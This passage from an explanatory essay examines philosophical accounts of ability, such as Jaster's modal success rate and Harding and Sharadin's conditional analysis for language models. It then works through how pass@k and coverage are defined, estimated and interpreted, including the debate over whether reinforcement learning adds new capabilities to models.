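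Some later philosophers treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, and an ability might likewise remain when something prevents its use. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

### Success in enough situations

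Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, replaces the single "would" with a proportion. On her view, a person has the ability to do A if and only if they do A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. She calls this proportion the modal success rate:

$$\text{modal success rate} = \frac{\text{relevant situations in which the person intends to do A and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which the person intends to do A}}$$

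A possible situation is a way things could go, whether or not they ever do. The good golfer keeps his ability when he misses an easy putt, because he holes such putts in most of the relevant possible situations. The bad darts player who hits a bullseye still lacks the ability to hit one, since he misses in nearly all of the relevant situations.

The definition refers to intending rather than trying because trying may itself be an action. If it is, the ability to try also needs explaining. Under a definition based on trying, being able to try would mean succeeding at trying when one tries to try, and so on without end.

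Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate from a person's track record, which is the share of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is evidence about the modal success rate but can be misleading if it is short. A model's observed success rate is evidence about its success probability in much the same way. The analogy is inexact because a success probability applies to one task under one group of settings, while Jaster's relevant situations may differ in many ways.

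Which situations are relevant depends on the context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thieves have taken Jane's bicycle. She can still ride a bicycle if the question is about her body and training, but not if it is about getting home this afternoon, because then her bicycle is gone in every relevant situation.

UNIFORM has no intentions, so the definition above doesn't apply to it directly. But Jaster extends her view to abilities that don't involve intention, such as hearing or digesting. For these abilities, a trigger replaces the intention, as food does for digestion, and the behaviour must count as a successful response to that trigger. If the trigger is a question and success is the right answer, UNIFORM succeeds in about one in 10 billion situations, so it lacks the ability on any sensible threshold.

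The denominator of the fraction can also be zero. Suppose a patient is in a coma, and every relevant situation includes the coma. She intends to raise her arm in none of them, so the proportion is either undefined or counted as zero. Either way, she lacks the ability. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that she has it, because if she intended to raise her arm, she would be awake and would raise it.

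### Typical and maximum performance

Someone may also do a thing well or badly, and a bare count of successes leaves this out. Jaster therefore gives each performance a value between 0 (too poor to count) and 1 (ideal). In her simplified model, the overall success rate combines reliability, $R$, with achievement, $A$:

$$SR = (m \times R) + (n \times A)$$

$R$ is the proportion of relevant situations in which the person performs the action at all. $A$ is the average value over all those situations, with complete failures counting as 0. The weights $m$ and $n$ depend on what matters in the context.

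Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in all ten situations, with a value of 0.5 each time, and another gets through it in only six, with a value of 0.9 each time. The steady pianist has an $R$ of 1 and an $A$ of 0.5, and the brilliant one has an $R$ of 0.6 and an $A$ of 0.54. If both weights are one half, the steady pianist leads by 0.75 to 0.57. If only achievement ($A$) counts, the brilliant one is slightly ahead.

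The average isn't always the right measure of achievement. Jaster thinks people sometimes judge a pianist by her best performance, an emergency doctor by his worst, and a fund manager by her average. So two people can agree about how each performer did on every occasion and still disagree about who is more able.

Psychologists distinguish tests of maximum performance, which ask people to do as well as they can, from tests of typical performance, which show what they usually do. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*. An intelligence test measures maximum performance, and a questionnaire about work habits measures typical performance.

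In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared typical and maximum performance in supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance from records of the cashiers' speed and accuracy at work, and maximum performance by having them ring up standard sets of groceries as well as they could. The two measures were weakly correlated, so a good test result was only weak evidence of who worked fastest on an ordinary day. In their view, people show their maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only for a short time.

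The distinction carries over to models, but the gap has different causes. Cashiers can work harder for five minutes than for a whole shift, while a model's results improve with a better prompt, better tools or more room for intermediate steps. Psychologists measure a cashier's maximum performance in a short test under favourable conditions, not by picking the luckiest of many tries. An evaluator who takes the best of a model's fifty attempts is partly selecting for luck, and that procedure would help UNIFORM too, if only by a minute amount.

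### Capabilities of language models

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They begin with three requirements for any account of a model's capabilities:

- **Reliability.** Other things being equal, the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. This is why a few hand-picked transcripts are weak evidence.
- **Competence and performance.** A model can have an ability without showing it, and can keep the same ability while different prompts or sampling methods bring out different results.
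- **Non-coincidence.** Accidental successes aren't evidence of an ability, and an account should explain why and help evaluators recognise them.

Reliability and the competence distinction by themselves lead to a simple definition: a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners implicitly hold this definition. They identify a model with its core function, which turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. The prompt, the temperature, the sampling method and even the program that splits text into tokens are therefore background conditions, like the light in the room where Kevin looks at vases.

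The simple definition fails the non-coincidence requirement. Kevin could get every vase right because he has seen them all and remembers the labels. Or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he would succeed reliably without being able to detect forgeries in general.

Both have happened with language models. Harding and Sharadin cite research from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It succeeded largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. In 2023, other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset they were using to test causal reasoning. These models are obsolete, but a newer model may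 also have seen a published test during training.

Harding and Sharadin add an if-clause to exclude such cases. In their conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA), a model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions that test for X: if the model's output is "best explained by its being directed at" X, then the model succeeds at X. This if-clause replaces "trying" in the older analysis. They use "trying" as shorthand for it, without claiming that models have a will.

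An explanation of this kind should predict what would happen if the input were slightly different. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a two-part test. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change doesn't matter. In their example, a model correctly answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. They compare this question with two prompts that lead to the same answer by another route. The table shows what to expect in each case, with UNIFORM added.

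| What produced the answer 57 | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Is it trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question, by adding | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An instruction to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No: a relevant change has no effect |
| An instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No: an irrelevant change can alter the answer |
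| UNIFORM, by luck | Almost any text | Almost any text | No: an irrelevant change can alter the answer |

The test doesn't require the answer to be right. A model that gave 56, then 57 after the change to 24, and 56 again after the rewording would count as trying to add and failing.

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and prepare many questions that test for it.
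2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and temperatures.
3. Under each set, put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to check whether each output is a try at X, and throw away the ones that aren't.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it is able to do X. If there is no such set, it isn't.

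Throwing outputs away can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model refuses to answer 40 of 100 questions, tries the other 60 and gets 57 right. Its success rate is 57% over all the questions but 95% over those it tried. If accidental successes don't count, the two figures are related by

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{try})$$

Here, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in the prompt, among other effects, raise the first factor by helping the model "pin down" which task it should do. A prompt that makes the model write out intermediate steps raises the second.

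The protocol also handles the golfer's miss, since a failed try lowers the success rate without settling whether the ability exists. A lucky darts player would pass the test for trying but fail the test for reliability. UNIFORM fails the test for trying, because the protocol would discard nearly all its outputs. If no outputs were left, the if-clause would never apply, and a logician might count the conditional as true by default. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims that rest on a very narrow range of tries. Jaster's treatment of the coma patient rules out the ability more definitely, because without tries there is no sufficiently high proportion of successes.

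### How much reliability is enough?

Neither account sets a numerical threshold. Jaster leaves the threshold to the context, and Harding and Sharadin say it depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

A near-zero threshold is a sensible attitude to risk but a strange standard for ability. UNIFORM also has some chance of producing hate speech, and this threshold would credit it with the capability if not for the clause about trying. The worry in such cases seems to be how often a model will do something. For that purpose, Harding and Sharadin themselves recommend measuring and reporting the model's propensity to try.

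A single percentage threshold wouldn't suit all harmless tasks either. Random guessing would get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it couldn't explain a model solving half of a set of difficult equations. So the threshold has to account for how often guessing would succeed and how well anyone can do the task.

A model's success rate under stated conditions doesn't depend on anyone's interests. If two evaluators agree that a model succeeds in 30% of attempts but disagree about whether it "can" do the task, they disagree about how high a success rate the word requires. Which threshold suits which use is a practical question. This distinction responds to people who may find it implausible that a model's abilities should depend on the interests of whoever is discussing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about context-dependent accounts of human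 ability.

CAMA also doesn't specify how to count repeated attempts at the same question. It requires reliability across questions, and the protocol as written takes one output per question. It therefore can't distinguish the imaginary model A, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, from model B, which always solves the same half of the tasks.

### Which conditions may vary?

CAMA requires success under only some background conditions, so an evaluator may look for the ones that suit a model best. Harding and Sharadin think this is also the fair way to compare models. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, just as it is unfair to test two people in a dim room if only one of them sees badly in the dark. For HELM, a collection of benchmarks from 2022, the developers instead chose to use the same prompts for all models because they regarded the prompt as the user's behaviour.

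Searching widely for a good prompt can make a model look more capable than it is. A prompt could contain the answer for the model to repeat. The clause about trying is meant to exclude this, but it doesn't exclude luck in choosing the prompt. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 20 questions each, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the prompt. There is about a 65% chance that at least one prompt will score 15 or more out of 20. The evaluator would have to test the best-scoring prompt on new questions to find out that it is no better than the others.

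Claims that a model lacks an ability are hard to confirm. The protocol's last step denies an ability if no suitable conditions exist, but nobody can test all possible conditions. Gwern's maxim has the same difficulty. Harding and Sharadin suggest a little further training as a practical alternative to trying more prompts. If the model then succeeds, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

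The line between a model and its conditions is also partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin propose counting whatever stays the same in every evaluation as part of the model. They treat a model that has been trained further as a new model, and they would do the same for a model inside a sufficiently complex scaffold. So an evaluator who gives a model a calculator program may have to say whether the original model can multiply large numbers or only the combination can.

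Sometimes the conditions in which a model is used matter more than the best available conditions. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the ability to produce harmful output. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model itself would still have the general ability, much as a glass full of packing material is still fragile. Conversely, a model that has memorised answers can succeed where it is used without having the general ability. Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that sells only vases he already knows, even if he couldn't judge any others.

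### What counts as trying?

Random sampling makes the test for trying harder to apply than the example suggests. Take the example of the model that answers "17 + 25 =" at a temperature of 1 and is right in 64.4% of draws. Adding up the squared probabilities of its four possible answers gives the chance that two draws agree:

$$0.644^2 + 0.237^2 + 0.087^2 + 0.032^2 \approx 0.48$$

If an evaluator rewords the question and samples another answer, it will differ from the first about 52% of the time, even if the wording has no effect. Taken literally, the test would mean that more than half of this model's outputs don't count as attempts at addition. The evaluator would instead have to compare how often each answer occurs before and after the rewording. Greedy decoding would also remove the problem, but it can hide what the model does under sampling.

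Systematic mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose a model always forgets to carry the one, so it answers 32 to 17 + 25 and 33 to 18 + 25. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes the test and counts as trying to add. But "adding without carrying" predicts its answers better than "adding" does. An evaluator who took that as the best explanation could use the clause meant to remove accidental successes to throw out these wrong answers. Only sums without a carry would be left, and the model would get all of them right.

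Harding and Sharadin accept that their test is only one way to apply the definition, and name several limits. The test can't distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour, such as real understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful. Some cases may therefore require researchers to intervene on the model's internal workings.

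The hardest case for the definition is a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human ratings usually leaves a model able to produce hate speech but makes it much less likely to try. They imagine training so effective that no prompt could get the model to try. Such a model seems to have lost the ability. But "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it, as it was of the man who couldn't bring himself to take a red sweet.

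They mention a possible repair from recent work on human abilities, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the agent. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability of all the texts that would count as carrying out the action. A model that gave those texts zero probability would then lack the ability. But softmax gives every text some probability, so someone would still have to decide how low the total can be before the action counts as unavailable.

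## What do repeated attempts reveal?

Harding and Sharadin leave open what to make of a model that fails nine times and then succeeds. Evaluators usually describe such results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for a single task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

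The table applies the formula to three programming problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs.

| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
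| Decode a text whose letters have moved around in groups of three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

Ten attempts at the third problem would probably all fail, but a thousand would almost certainly produce at least one correct program. The formula applies only when attempts don't influence each other, so it doesn't cover a model that reads the error message from its last program and corrects the mistake. Such a model may need far fewer tries.

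### From a search budget to pass@k

The measure came from work on automatic programming. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into working C++ code. The system produced up to 100 candidate translations for each line, then tried combinations, starting with the most probable, until one passed a set of tests or it reached a limit of B trials. They reported the "success rate at B". The first combination was correct for about 25% of the programs, and their best method reached 44.7% within 100 trials.

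Those trials were steps in an ordered search, so the system never tested the same program twice. It also had to submit a single final program, which had to pass further tests the system hadn't seen.

Chen and colleagues credited the idea to Kulal and colleagues but changed both features. Their attempts were independent random draws, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems, the largest Codex model scored 28.8% with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. Codex is long obsolete, but researchers still use this version of pass@k and have extended it to mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers.

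### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts at each task and note whether any succeeded. The result is correct on average but noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per task and used all of them. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, they estimated pass@k as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

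The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts chosen at random include no success. If there are fewer than *k* failures, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 1.

Any *k* of the *n* independent attempts are statistically equivalent to *k* new ones. Each selection therefore gives the right result on average, so the estimator, which averages over all selections, is unbiased.

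Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and an evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts from 10, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the first formula gives only $1 - 0.7^5$, or 0.832.

The second figure would be exact if *p* were known to be 0.3, but 3 out of 10 is an estimate. Errors in that estimate don't cancel, because pass@k rises more slowly as *p* increases. Overestimating *p* therefore raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

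For a smaller example of the bias, suppose *p* is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator who samples two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. Putting the observed rate into the formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% respectively, which average 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when the number of attempts was more than five times *k*. A model could therefore seem to improve just because an evaluator sampled it more often.

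Both the formula and the estimator need real attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluators who take *n* to be the number of tests run on a single program. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests counts as one failed attempt, not seven successes.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

For a set of tasks, evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. This average is also called coverage. Averaging the tasks' success probabilities first would overstate how much retries help. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, the average is 50%, but retries help much less than they would if every task had a 50% chance.

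| Attempts per task | Half at 90%, half at 10% | All at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.7% | almost 100% |

The easy half needs hardly any retries, so most of the extra attempts on those tasks are wasted. After ten attempts, each hard task still has a 35% chance of remaining unsolved. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average score always gives an upper bound on coverage. For two or more attempts, coverage reaches this bound only if all tasks are equally hard. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for repeated security assessments, where a planner who assumed equal difficulty would expect too much from the later rounds.

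Codex's results fall well below this bound. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every HumanEval problem, ten attempts would have solved 96.7% of them, but they solved 46.8%. (Models A and B, the two imaginary models with the same score of 50%, are the extreme cases of equal and unequal difficulty.)

### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the best-known experiment on repeated attempts, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used much larger values of *k*. They made 10,000 attempts per problem with two Llama 3 models on school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They also tested smaller models on some of these tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, where models repair faults in real software, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and made 250 attempts per problem. Every attempt started afresh from the same prompt.

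The table shows three of their results. The last column shows what the coverage would have been, with the same one-attempt score, if all tasks had been equally hard.

| Model and tasks | 1 attempt | Many attempts | If equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
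| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | almost 100% |

These models were weak even in 2024, and the individual scores are now of historical interest. What later researchers took up was the shape of the curves. Coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude, and for most models and tasks it roughly followed

$$-\ln(\text{coverage}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants for a given model and set of tasks. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of *k*.

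*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is odd, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Doubling the number of attempts squares that chance, so two doublings take it from 10% to 1% and then to 0.01%. Under a power law with *b* = 1, each doubling only halves the unsolved share, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%.

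They resolved the puzzle by looking at how success probabilities vary between tasks. Suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing *k* times is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is a power law for large *k*, although every single task follows an exponential. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks whose *p* is well above 1/*k*, and most of the unsolved ones have a *p* of about 1/*k* or less. The curve therefore depends on how many very hard tasks the set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that coverage follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then.

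A reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems supported this. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average over all problems followed a power law. The one-attempt success rates also had the long tail of tiny values that the theory requires. The slow, steady rise in coverage therefore depends on the mixture of problems as much as on the model. The same model on problems of more equal difficulty would show a steeper curve that levelled off sooner.

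### Predicting results beyond the attempts made

If the distribution of difficulty determines the curve, an evaluator could estimate the distribution from a few attempts and predict the rest of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known power law. Their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting.

Such forecasts depend on an assumption about tasks that the model has hardly ever solved. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) showed that *n* attempts per task determine coverage only up to *k* = *n*, except in special cases. Testing more tasks doesn't raise that limit if the evaluator knows only how many tasks had no success, one success and so on.

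The earlier example can show why. In that set, half the tasks have a *p* of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Suppose that in a second set, 32% of tasks have a *p* of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. With three attempts per task, both sets give no success on 36.5% of tasks, one success on 13.5%, two on 13.5% and three on 36.5%, so adding more tasks would not reveal a difference. With ten attempts per task, the model would solve 83% of the first set and 68% of the second at least once. With unlimited attempts, it would solve all of the first set but still only 68% of the second.

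Singh and Singh measured how much this matters in practice, using Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which failure rates at *k* = 1,000 would be compatible with the results of only 16 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible rate was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the two sets of mathematics results fell to about 3%. The four combinations were chosen as case studies, so they don't show how wide the range usually is.

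Even 10,000 attempts can't separate impossible problems from very hard ones. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 competitive programming problems in these records, but a problem with a *p* of 1 in 100,000 would produce no success in 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* notes that a tiny positive probability of success can put a task out of reach of any real budget or deadline, although in theory unlimited attempts would solve it.

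### Lucky guesses

With unlimited attempts, pass@k would not measure ability. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve every problem. This includes UNIFORM, the program that picks its tokens at random. At realistic values of *k*, the risk that lucky guesses inflate the score depends on how easy the answers are to guess.

On a question with four options, someone who picks at random has a 76.3% chance of at least one right answer in five attempts, 94.4% in ten and 99.7% in twenty. A blind guesser would therefore score a pass@10 of about 94% on a test made up of such questions. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, leaves out purely multiple-choice tests when it measures pass@k.

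Open questions with short answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice questions, but repeated attempts can still succeed by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guesser has a 64% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that because they can rule out implausible numbers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k*, the number of attempts, between about 2 and 32, but no single range suits every test. Ten attempts are too many for a four-option question, while even thousands of random texts would almost never pass a demanding set of software tests.

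A more direct check is to read the reasoning behind the right answers. Brown and colleagues did this for 105 solutions to school mathematics problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the expected final answer. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. On problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, where luck should matter most, it was sound in 11 of 15 solutions. Of the other four, one had faulty reasoning and three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. That problem was also the only one in the set for which the larger Llama model never produced the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

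In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after further training. They also read the solutions to school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution with the right answer had correct reasoning. On a much harder competition, this was true of 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. This standard is lenient, because the other right answers to a problem may still have been lucky. But the results rule out guessing as the whole explanation for success on most of these problems, at least the school ones.

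### Picking out the right answer

If one of a hundred answers is right, it helps the user only if there is a way to identify it. A proof checker can do this in formal mathematics, and programmers can run tests. Most other work has no such verifier, so pass@k there measures how often a user would succeed if they could always recognise a right answer.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on programming problems. The model solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose a program that passed. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, so most of the gain from retrying depended on having the tests.

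Brown and colleagues found a wider gap in competition mathematics. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to select one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a second network that rates answers), and by combining the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from solving 40.50% of problems to solving 41.41%.

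Voting stops improving because it converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. In 20 attempts the right answer appears at least once 99.9% of the time, but with enough attempts the vote almost always goes to the wrong one. If the most common wrong answer had only 20%, the vote would almost always be right, although a single attempt would still usually fail. So more votes help on some questions and hurt on others. The "identifiability gap" is Bay and Yearick's term for the difference between coverage and the success of such selection. They find that votes settle within a few dozen attempts.

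A change that improves pass@k can make the chosen answers worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines power sampling, which shifts probability towards answers the model already gives high probability. Across the problems in its test, correct answers gained probability, but the strongest wrong answer gained more. For example, if the right answer rises from 30% to 35% while the strongest wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%, pass@k increases for every *k*, but the vote switches from right to wrong.

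Verifiers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, so a program could pass by chance. Leaving those problems out made little difference to their results. They also found that, for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, some solutions that the dataset listed as correct failed the tests. Retrying increases the chance that at least one wrong program will pass. If a test suite lets through 1% of wrong programs, a model that writes only wrong programs has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

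### Temperature and budget

The effect of temperature on pass@k depends on *k*. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. To see how this can happen, we can return to the sum 17 + 25 and its four possible tokens, add a second question on which the right answer has only the second-highest score, and average the results over the two.

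| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 86% |
| 1 | 44% | 97% |
| 2 | 37% | 98% |

A low temperature makes the model give its most likely answer more often, which helps on the first question and hurts on the second. Ten attempts are plenty for the first question at any of these temperatures, so a higher temperature does little harm there and makes success on the second more likely. The ranking of two models tested at the same temperature may therefore change with *k*. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from one attempt to 256, because training can raise one end of it and lower the other.

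The number of attempts is also a poor measure of cost. In Brown and colleagues' software tests, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek's extra attempts gave it an unfair advantage if attempts are the measure, but it solved the most problems for the least money. To get DeepSeek's result in practice, a user would have to be able to run the hidden tests to find the one good repair among five. The same is true of the 56% that DeepSeek reached with 250 attempts, which Brown and colleagues compared with the 43% that was then the record for a single attempt.

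## Does training add abilities or make existing ones show more often?

Many researchers treat coverage at a large *k* as a measure of everything a model can do. They have tested this idea mainly in a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training that turns ordinary language models into reasoning models. In the form of reinforcement learning under dispute, a model attempts each training problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer or pass a set of tests. The training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of rewarded attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

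Training often raises single-attempt scores a great deal. But if the model could already solve the same problems within a few hundred attempts, it may have learned only to give its good answers more often, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening doesn't add capability if we measure capability by coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

### Where the curves cross

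In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the starting (base) models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples, and each made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6, with the number depending on the benchmark.

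The trained models were ahead when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and training raises this to 60% on four fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. The base model overtakes it at 32 attempts and approaches 100% with more, while the trained model can't exceed 80%.

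Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its results on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Not every training algorithm scored below the base model at 256 attempts. Three of the six compared on these problems ended between 0.1 and 0.6 points above it, which is closer to a tie than to a decline.

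The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion as the averages. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

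Yue and colleagues then examined whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text probable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here, $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so it was quite likely to write them. But the test covered only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive token that the base model was unlikely to produce. In a 500-token solution, a single token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the text a thousand times less likely but raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

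They concluded that the training mostly makes the model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach. They acknowledged that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but the base models needed only 128 or 1,024, which is practical to run.

Lucky guesses were a more serious concern, but the solutions the researchers read by hand suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on problems it rarely solved. The trained model produced at least one soundly reasoned solution for 23 of 25 school problems and for 4 of the 6 AIME problems left after excluding those that were easy to guess. Each count was one fewer than the base model's. Guessing has little effect on programming results, and these showed the same pattern as the mathematics results.

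Coverage did rise with another kind of training. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every value of *k* tested. So pass@k can show an improvement at large *k* when a model has learned something from an outside source.

### Right answers with sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k is a flawed measure because base models often reach the right answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning and still get credit. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. It uses the usual estimator, but *c* is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

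The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems themselves.

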